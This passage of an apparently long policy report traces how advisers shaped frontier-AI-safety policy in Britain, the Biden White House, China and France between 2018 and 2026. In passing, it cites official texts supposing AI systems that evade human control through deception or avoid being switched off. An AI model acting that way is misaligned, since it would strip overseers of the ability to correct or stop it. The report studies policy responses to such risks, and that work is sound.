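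The timing doesn't fit, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak could have heard about it early, since its organisers had gathered signatures beforehand, but the two sources may also have merged the events of two weeks. Sunak told the story himself three years later, in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled the executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said, "The pace of development was surprising even to them." He is not quite a neutral source either, since by then he had advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, as Elliott (2026) reported in *Rishi Sunak On AI*.

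Downing Street's statement after the meeting is better evidence because it dates from the same day. It listed the risks that Sunak and the executives had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This seems to have been Downing Street's first public acknowledgement that AI might pose an existential threat. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, reproduced the text and treated it as news. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) But Downing Street did not say who had raised the subject, and it still defended the "agile" approach of the March white paper, so Sunak's public language had changed but his policy had not yet.

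### Hogarth's taskforce

On 7 June, during his first visit to the White House as prime minister, Sunak announced that Britain would hold a global summit on AI safety. The extinction declaration had come out a week earlier, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at that moment as "in a state of panic". But if Perrigo's sources are right about the May invitation, Sunak's staff were planning the summit before the declaration appeared.

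Hogarth was appointed chair of the taskforce on 18 June. Under him, it shifted from building British models towards testing other developers' models for danger, and in September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, an investor who ran the start-up programme Entrepreneur First and chaired the government's research agency ARIA, had helped design the taskforce in the spring, according to a 2024 profile in Time. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. Before 2023, he told the magazine, governments had protocols for talking to one another but not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

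Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge, had become a policy adviser in the department in April. When Rajkumar left in 2024, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen", as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported, and Clifford praised him just as warmly. Farewell messages tend to be generous, but both men were in a position to know what he had done. Another investor, Henry de Zoete, served as Sunak's adviser on AI in Downing Street, and the AI Security Institute now lists him as its director.

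These men only partly fit the definition of an informal advisory group. They held separate posts, some of them publicly announced, and they appear in the accounts more as colleagues on one project than as a circle that met to persuade the prime minister. Sunak had already said he wanted to act. They contributed their understanding of the technology and their ability to hire others who understood it. By the autumn, Hogarth had an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

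### The summit team and the founding of AISI

Sunak chose Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford University, as his representatives, or "sherpas", to prepare the summit. On 8 November 2023, a week after the summit and two days before his job ended, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee how they had worked. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), is the most useful public record of the episode, because a named participant answered hostile questions while his memory was fresh.

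He had joined the department only ten weeks earlier. The hurry was deliberate. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models due in 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody, including their makers, could predict what they would be able to do. His team talked to the White House and the US Commerce Department every week, and daily towards the end. It also did a lot of work with the Chinese government.

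China's presence shaped the timetable. On the first day, 1 November, all 28 countries at Bletchley Park discussed the risks together. On the second, Sunak met a smaller group of friendly governments and the companies, while the 28 countries' ministers, including China's, continued their discussions in a separate room. Clifford said the team had decided early on that China would not attend Sunak's meeting, because Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers and the testing involved national security.

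He told the MPs that in the summer the team would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. The summit produced more than that. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named catastrophic risks such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon. They also commissioned a report from Bengio on the state of the science and agreed to hold two more summits. Nine companies said they would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of them had already made voluntary promises to the White House, and Clifford's team added the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

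The government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November as a permanent successor to the British taskforce, with Hogarth still in the chair (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence beside Clifford, said it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that ministers had promised to keep funding at the same level until the end of the decade. The institute already had researchers, and each discussion at the summit had opened with a presentation of their early results, though Mian admitted that much of the work had not yet been peer reviewed. The institute's creation is at the fourth level on the scale of influence, because officials had carried out the decision.

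By then Sunak's view had changed since March. A Government Office for Science paper, published alongside his speech on AI in late October, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future frontier model could pose an existential threat. According to City A.M.'s *No10*, the paper still described this as "highly unlikely", because the AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures and avoid being switched off. At the end of the summit, Sunak claimed that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, Associated Press, 2023).

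### What would have happened without the advisers

ChatGPT probably did more than any adviser to draw the prime minister's attention to AI. Phillips's team had been passing on alarming reports since 2020 or soon after, but policy hardly changed. After ChatGPT's release, similar warnings led to a taskforce, a summit and an institute within a year. Ritchie and colleagues also treat the release as the trigger. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Britain had changed prime ministers twice in between, and Sunak was more interested in technology than most politicians.

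The Cabinet briefing needed no special group either. Fleming and McLean had posts that more or less obliged them to explain a technology that was so prominent in the news. Sunak also did not need an adviser to arrange his meeting with the executives. Altman was touring Europe that month and also met President Emmanuel Macron of France, whose government created no comparable institute in 2023. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that meeting worried executives was not enough to make a government create an institute. The companies' agreement in May and June did matter, because AISI had no legal power to demand a model and would otherwise have had little to test before release.

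Even the idea of a summit was old. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, though on the ethical use of AI. This fits Kingdon's theory that proposals lie around until a window opens. There was also a political motive. James Heale, a journalist at *The Spectator*, wrote shortly before Bletchley that some people in No 10 thought Sunak could score wins on technology.

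The advisers' influence is easier to see in the details. Ministers had announced the AI taskforce and its budget before they appointed Hogarth, so it would have existed without him, but it might well have spent the money on computers and British models, as originally planned. Without someone like Clifford, the summit might have been later or vaguer, and civil servants with no contacts in the companies would have found it harder to get nine signatures in ten weeks. None of this can be proved from the public record. But the same people helped design the taskforce, recruited its staff and negotiated at the summit, and the institute that came out of it looks much more like what they wanted than what the March white paper proposed.

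Phillips warned in *The Spectator* that AI companies could end up "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same metaphor at the close of the summit. This is at most weak evidence of influence, because the expression is common in Britain and each man might have chosen it independently.

### Did extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Many researchers and campaigners disliked the direction Sunak had taken. Before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted criticism of the event's narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", but credited Sunak with trying to lead. Some critics suspected that a small network had captured the government's AI policy. Donors associated with effective altruism had funded several of the taskforce's outside partners, and some of the companies the taskforce was meant to test had ties to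 the same movement. The government denied that effective altruists were steering its policy.

Hogarth's investments raised the more concrete question of whether he could profit from his government role. He told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that he was selling valuable holdings because of the role. The New York Times reported in 2026 that these included his stake in Anthropic, a company worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly soon worth $900 billion. The sales suggest that he did not take the job for profit, but they do not answer the objection that a man who made his career investing in AI companies will tend to see AI as they do.

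The critics' best example was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had set up the centre in 2018 to help organisations use data and AI responsibly, and some officials expected it to become an independent body with legal powers to examine public-sector algorithms. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* disclosed that ministers had disbanded the board of eight experts in September 2023 without a public announcement. The board had dealt with tools already in use, at a time when public bodies were using algorithms to predict welfare fraud and analyse convictions for sexual crimes.

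Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the decision to close it, which he said nobody had discussed with him beforehand. He also thought talk of artificial general intelligence was misleading, because even someone who accepts the idea still has to say what regulators should do about it now. Another member, who spoke anonymously, said the board had kept minutes and worked openly. Ministers were replacing this formal body with a looser pool of experts whom officials could call on for particular projects, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what advice ministers received.

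The department replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it was now drawing on a broader range of expertise, including that of former board members. Mian told MPs that the press had "massively oversold" the division between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction. Clifford also rejected the division, pointing out that one of AISI's presentations at Bletchley was about bias. The presentation showed a chatbot giving less ambitious advice when a user's words suggested a working-class background.

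The centre's troubles began before the taskforce was set up, so neglect seems a better explanation than displacement, even though the timing fits the critics' account. A former senior official told The Record that by the centre's fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Its main standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, was voluntary. Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, pointed out that only six such reports had appeared in over a year. The March white paper, written before the turn to extreme risks, did not mention the standard. The critics have a stronger case about attention. Sunak said in 2026 that a prime minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system, and in 2023 frontier safety was the part of AI policy treated as one.

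### No binding law

Phillips welcomed the summit but thought the government was relying on the companies' goodwill. He wanted an independent body to audit the risks of each new model before release, and suggested a cap on the computing power used for training and physical "kill switches" around advanced systems. That July a London think tank had presented No 10's advisers with a paper that discussed licences for the most powerful models. Ministers put none of these ideas into law.

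Clark's committee had asked for something smaller, a narrowly focused AI bill. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, came the day before Clifford and Mian gave evidence and did not include one. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked why. Mian answered that no regulator had shown that it lacked the powers it needed, and gave data protection and competition as examples. This was a reasonable answer about the uses of AI, but no regulator was responsible for the development of frontier models. Mian did say that the gap was in safety, and that the government was filling it with testing and international agreements. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government wanted to understand the models first, then use what it learned to inform its rules.

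The arrangement therefore depended on the companies' promises. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was a public statement, not a treaty, and that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Sunak had announced in June that the three leading laboratories would open their models to the taskforce, but in November officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements. They had not asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Clifford considered it enough to test each system in the form the public would use. The New York Times found in 2026 that the institute still had no regulatory power and that companies did not tell it how they trained their models.

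## The Biden White House, 2023 to January 2025: a small circle with the president's support

Joe Biden's advisers on AI had no trouble reaching him. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff from February 2023, controlled the president's diary, and Zients's deputy Bruce Reed led the work on AI. Reed had worked for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had fought technology companies over privacy. Arati Prabhakar, an applied physicist, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Jake Sullivan was national security adviser. Ben Buchanan, the group's specialist, was a Georgetown University professor who had written books on hacking and AI before becoming the White House's special adviser on AI.

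In June 2023, White House officials said senior staff were meeting two or three times a week about AI. These staff came close to being an informal advisory group, but they were all working within their posts, and the president had asked for the work.

As in Downing Street, people who worried about advanced AI already worked in the White House before ChatGPT's release, but a response to frontier risk came only after it. Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2022, OSTP also published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered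 issues such as privacy and discrimination and had no means of enforcement. Neither policy required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### From the first demonstration to the company chiefs

Biden first saw ChatGPT in 2023, around the time the rest of the country was discovering it (Shivaram, 2024, *Biden's legacy on AI policy*). On 4 April he discussed AI with PCAST, the formal advisory council, which Prabhakar co-chaired and whose members included academics and executives from Microsoft and Google. AIP's *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* describes a private meeting after brief public remarks, so even a council with a charter and a published membership could advise the president behind closed doors. When a reporter asked Biden that day whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be." The Associated Press report of the exchange, carried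 by Fortune, adds that he said companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them.

A month later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included Zients, Reed, Prabhakar and Sullivan (White House, 2023). The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to check that a system was safe, and how to protect it from attackers. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". His language was firmer than in April, and he had probably heard much the same warnings from his staff in between.

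The guest list was narrow. It left out Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2023), whose company, Meta, was then the most prominent American company releasing its model weights for free. The government also announced $140 million for AI research and a plan to assess existing models. David Harris, a lecturer at Berkeley, told reporters not to expect "anything particularly meaningful" from the meeting but called it a good start, according to AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023).

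Reed's team consulted more people over the summer. In June Biden met researchers and critics of the industry at a San Francisco hotel, among them the head of Common Sense Media, Reed's former employer. Harris held separate discussions with civil rights and labour leaders. On 21 July seven companies, this time including Meta, promised to let outsiders test their models before release and to look especially for biological and cyber dangers. The promises were voluntary, but they gave the White House a text to build on.

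This was closer to George's "multiple advocacy" than the biologists' meeting with Clinton was, because people with different fears could each put their case to the president. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) lists two meetings of Biden's science council and two of his Cabinet that discussed AI before the order. It also describes scientists telling him about the benefits, including a Nobel laureate in physics who explained how AI might help to study the origins of the universe. At least in the published accounts, the president heard less from opponents of any new federal rules.

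### What caught Biden's attention

Reed told Boak and O'Brien how the president came to care about AI. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Reed described him as "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". One weekend at Camp David, Reed and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

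The film cannot have started the policy, though it has become the best-known detail of the episode. It opened in American cinemas in July 2023, after the meetings with PCAST, the executives and the San Francisco critics. Reed himself implied that the president was already concerned before he saw it. Reed was also speaking just before a major announcement, when the White House had good reason to portray Biden as curious and engaged. Clinton, by contrast, had read the thriller about germ weapons before he heard from the experts.

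The faked voice is a more convincing example of a demonstration that changed policy. Biden talked about it in public, joking that he had watched one of the fakes and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" According to Boak and O'Brien, the prospect of false images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material, and he wanted to protect older people from fraudulent phone calls. Those concerns appear in the order, but they are fairly different from frontier risk, so the president's strongest personal interest differed somewhat from that of his specialists.

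Officials also saw a demonstration of the more extreme danger. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a small black box onto the White House grounds containing a dozen test tubes of ingredients that might cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes his audience as a room full of White House officials. A physical demonstration is more memorable than a memo, but it cannot show how likely a terrorist would be to assemble the ingredients successfully.

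### The executive order of October 2023

On Thursday 26 October, Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office to go through the final text. They had planned to spend 30 minutes but spent 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. Zients recalled the president telling his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the following Monday, 30 October, just under six months after the meeting with the company chiefs.

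Most of the order concerned other things, such as discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. The provisions on frontier risk, in Section 4, applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general models that could seriously threaten security, economic stability or public health. Its three examples were a model that made it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that enabled powerful cyberattacks, and one that could evade human control through deception.

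The order's firmest tool was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. Any company training or planning to train such a model had to tell the Commerce Department what it was doing, how it protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the department wrote a better definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, roughly five times the outside estimates of around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, the best-known model of the day. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

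None of this gave the government power to stop a release, even if a company reported alarming test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write voluntary guidance on testing. But the companies' reports would at least give officials information that Sunak's government could get only by asking for it.

Section 4 also covered companies that make DNA to order. OSTP had to design a system for screening orders for dangerous sequences, and agencies that funded biological research would then require grant recipients to use suppliers that followed it. CSET noted that finding DNA synthesis in an order about AI might surprise some readers, and took its inclusion as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major part of AI safety. The logic is that an AI system may help someone design a pathogen, but that person still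 has to obtain the physical material, and officials can place a check at that step.

### What agencies carried out, and the 2024 memorandum

The order set deadlines of between 90 days and a year for most tasks, and the earliest were for safety and security. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to obtain reports from developers. The administration later said that agencies had completed every task on time, but this was its own count and included tasks for which agencies had only published a draft. Commerce did not propose a permanent rule for quarterly reports until September 2024 and had not finalized it when Biden left office.

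The US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, began work inside NIST. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had come from Biden's economic staff and had helped write the order, so a member of the wider White House team was now carrying out the policy. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, about a tenth of what Britain had committed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. It and the British institute then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Biden circle therefore achieved something at the fourth level of influence, but the result was small and mostly voluntary.

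Under Section 4, Sullivan and Reed also had to oversee a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order. It made the safety institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to examine at least two frontier models before their release. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests for cyber dangers, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological ones. An accompanying framework prohibited using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

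Much of the memorandum, however, urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and treated America's lead over China as a security interest. By September 2024 the circle was also responsible for helping AI companies build as well as for restraining them. That month Zients, Reed and Sullivan met AI executives again, with Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm among the officials present. ABC News' *Top AI business leaders meet with Biden administration* described the subject of the meeting as the industry's needs.

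The 180 days ran until April 2025. Donald Trump won the election twelve days after Biden signed the memorandum, and he would be in office for the last three months of that period.

### The dispute over funded fellows and RAND

Critics on the right and left accused a network of wealthy donors of pushing for the order to focus on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was at the centre of the network. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The foundation had close links to effective altruism, so the argument resembled the one about Sunak's taskforce.

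The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. According to Open Philanthropy, its own fellowship placed a first class of 15 people working on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists executive branch offices among the possible hosts for a later class. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate organisation, also placed fellows. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

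Buchanan joined the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an established way for agencies to borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and documents the Examiner obtained show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy therefore did not pay for his White House work, although it had funded the centre where he built his career.

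The accusation about drafting focuses on RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Matheny in a September 2024 letter that RAND had played an "outsized role" in writing the order, especially section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He relied on reporting by Brendan Bordelon of *Politico*, who had found that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, and that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic.

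Cruz's most specific argument was that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was well advanced. He may have been describing ideas that RAND had already sent to the White House, or ideas that many specialists shared by then. Researchers would have to compare RAND's dated drafts with the government's earlier ones to tell which.

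A written draft and an acknowledgement by RAND's own head indicate that RAND helped to write the order. Its spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz's letter. The claim that the donors' money determined the content is only an inference. The Examiner conceded that Buchanan's and Matheny's links to CSET do not mean that the centre or its donors dictated their opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

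Other people in government wanted some of the same provisions. The Jerusalem Post, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that Biden's White House had a biosecurity team of about 30 by the end of his term. Such a team would have had its own reasons to support screening DNA orders, regardless of foundation funding. The companies had already promised in July to test for biological and cyber dangers. The rest of the order also included long passages addressing the concerns of labour and civil rights groups, which had pressed the White House hard. This fits badly with a takeover by people who cared only about catastrophe.

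Cruz's letter is partisan and was written less than two months before an election. It portrays the order as a plan to control speech, which is a strange reading of rules on computing clusters and weapons tests, although section 4 did include guidance on labelling synthetic content. Cruz also argued that the order protected established companies. The reporting duty applied only above a very high computing threshold that few start-ups came near, but the established companies had helped to shape the debate and could handle the paperwork.

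His complaint about secrecy deserves more weight. More than six weeks after the signing, the public learned from a news article that an outside organisation had supplied draft text, and that it had received a large grant from an Anthropic investor's foundation. No law required the White House to disclose this earlier. Under the 2005 ruling on Cheney's energy group, outsiders can contribute any amount of text without triggering disclosure rules, as long as they have no vote or veto.

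### What the circle expected

After leaving government, Buchanan explained the thinking behind the policy in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. He said he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems during Trump's term, perhaps just short of being able to do almost any mental task a person can. He based this more on the steady improvement of the models than on any secret finding. He thought the White House's task had been to understand the technology early and lay foundations, since heavy rules written in 2023 might have suited the wrong technology.

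Klein pressed Buchanan on the point that foundations seem a modest response to something that might arrive within four years. On jobs, Buchanan could point to studies and principles but had no developed plan. The administration had also left legislation, the most durable step, to Congress, which did not act. Shivaram reported in December 2024 that lawmakers of both parties were interested but that Congress was "still moving at a Washington pace". Alondra Nelson, who had led OSTP earlier in Biden's term, told her that the White House had shown that government can move quickly. But it had done so by using powers that the next president could use to reverse the policy just as quickly.

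### The revocation

The circle had reason to expect the order's repeal. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and the Republican platform that July promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it, along with many other Biden orders, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told his staff to review all agency actions under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. He had not revoked the 2024 memorandum on his first day, but the review covered it because it had resulted from the revoked order.

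The duty to report training runs and test results ended immediately, because it depended on the order and Commerce had never finished its permanent rule. The biosecurity staff shrank more slowly, through cuts and reorganisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing three former officials, reported that at times nobody at the White House was working solely on biosecurity. The administration also cast doubt on the screening policy for DNA suppliers and was late in replacing it. By July 2026, however, OSTP was again planning a group to monitor AI's use in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

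The safety institute lasted longer. It had employees and a place in the Commerce Department, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the reporting duty. The five advisers had access only to Biden, though it was better access than almost any group before them had had. His chief of staff was one of the five, and Biden let meetings run over.

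## China and France, 2018 to 2026: experts near power under different priorities

Few people outside China's leadership know who advises Xi Jinping in private, so the evidence of how experts reach him comes mostly from official occasions. The best documented is the "collective study session" of the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the members meet to study one policy question roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. One or more experts from universities or think tanks give a lecture, and Xi makes a speech. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that a session lasts about two hours and covers a subject Xi considers a priority.

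The state news agency, Xinhua, then publishes a summary, or readout. Its readouts of the AI sessions covered Xi's speech at length and named the lecturer, but did not report what the lecturer said. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says these meetings also serve to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders and improve their image. A readout is therefore good evidence of what Xi wants officials to do, but not of who persuaded him.

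### Two lectures to the Politburo

Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the first lecture on AI on 31 October 2018. He also sat on a committee the government had formed that year to help carry out its national AI plan. In his speech, Xi described AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and he wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Near the end, after remarks on health care, housing and smart cities, he turned to risk, asking officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, study the legal and ethical questions, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

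The second session followed on 25 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled foreign investors with its R1 model. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. Xi called for Chinese high-end chips and basic software, more computing power, and AI education at every stage of schooling. Xinhua gave his speech six paragraphs, including one on danger, in which he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for faster lawmaking and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

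This was stronger language than in 2018, and the request for monitoring and emergency systems was new. But neither readout specifies which risks Xi meant. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and until then regulators writing about AI had mostly used it in connection with political content. Xi may have meant systems that escape human control, or chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers about the Party.

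The party leadership had left the same ambiguity in July 2024, when it called in a major policy document for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The document mentioned AI alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, thought the call for oversight potentially significant, but added that China's leaders were acutely worried about falling further behind the United States.

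### The scholars behind China's safety association

The Chinese scientists best known for warning of AI catastrophe reached the leadership by routes other than Politburo lectures. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces their work through dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese articles and party documents. It profiles four people, and neither Politburo lecturer is among them.

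Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species", and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi has praised him in a public letter, though for his science. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert body that called, in its 2021 ethical norms, for AI to remain under human control at all times. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction and sits on a national committee on AI governance.

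Foreign contacts helped the Chinese scholars. Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and attended the Bletchley summit that November, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute. In February 2025, at the Paris AI summit, the scholars launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the association gave China a claim to join the network of national institutes, which had left China out.

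The association is a coalition of existing bodies, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua. As of June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's AISI had about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association does not test models, though some members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, which suggests that the founders had two audiences in mind.

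It is also not an informal advisory group in this report's sense, because it has a public name, a website and known member institutions. Fu said the government had supported its creation, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry was responsible. They describe its leaders as "policy entrepreneurs" in roughly Kingdon's sense, and do not document a private circle that meets Xi to discuss AI risk.

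Whether these scholars influenced Xi can only be inferred. Singer and colleagues thought they "may" have, because Xi and other officials had begun to speak more concretely about danger. A small overlap in wording adds little evidence. In Paris the association called for early warning of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and two months later Xi asked for early warning of risks, but Chinese officials also use that phrase for floods and epidemics. Singer and colleagues also believed that Beijing backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions.

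There are some signs of influence below the top leadership. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments published by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body issued a second version of its AI safety framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) read as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Expert concern had therefore entered an official text, though this doesn't show that the association's members put it there. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", and according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, Xi stressed China's competitive advantages. A session on industry would have had that emphasis anyway, so it is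 little evidence of whether he was still worried about safety.

### Cédric O and the French position

In France, Cédric O (O is his full surname), an investor in the company that the rules would affect, attracted the most attention. He was a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's party, En Marche. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of that company, Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that builds large language models, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024.

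The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act. The original proposal regulated AI by its use, with the strictest duties for high-risk areas such as recruitment and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used the models. That month O helped organise an open letter in which about 150 European companies argued that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

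Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, documented how easily the start-ups got access. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives met a senior European Commission official just over two months after the company was founded. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. He had no obvious reason to invent this, but a founder might exaggerate his influence. The passage the campaigners quote does not identify the announcement.

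Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a formal advisory committee on generative AI on 19 September 2023, with 15 named members and six months to propose changes to the national strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led it. The members included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Joëlle Barral of Google and Yann LeCun of Meta, who had publicly dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. A trade unionist, a law professor and several researchers also sat on the committee. The government's announcement, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), describes Cédric O as a "consultant" and former secretary of state, without mentioning Mistral.

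The same announcement described mastering these algorithms as part of a battle for sovereignty, and Aghion wanted to study how France could catch up with American and Chinese investment. The committee's leaders gave Macron their report in March 2024, according to a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. Negotiators had reached a deal on the Act about three months earlier, so the report came too late to affect it. Any influence that O and Mensch had on the French position must have come through other contacts.

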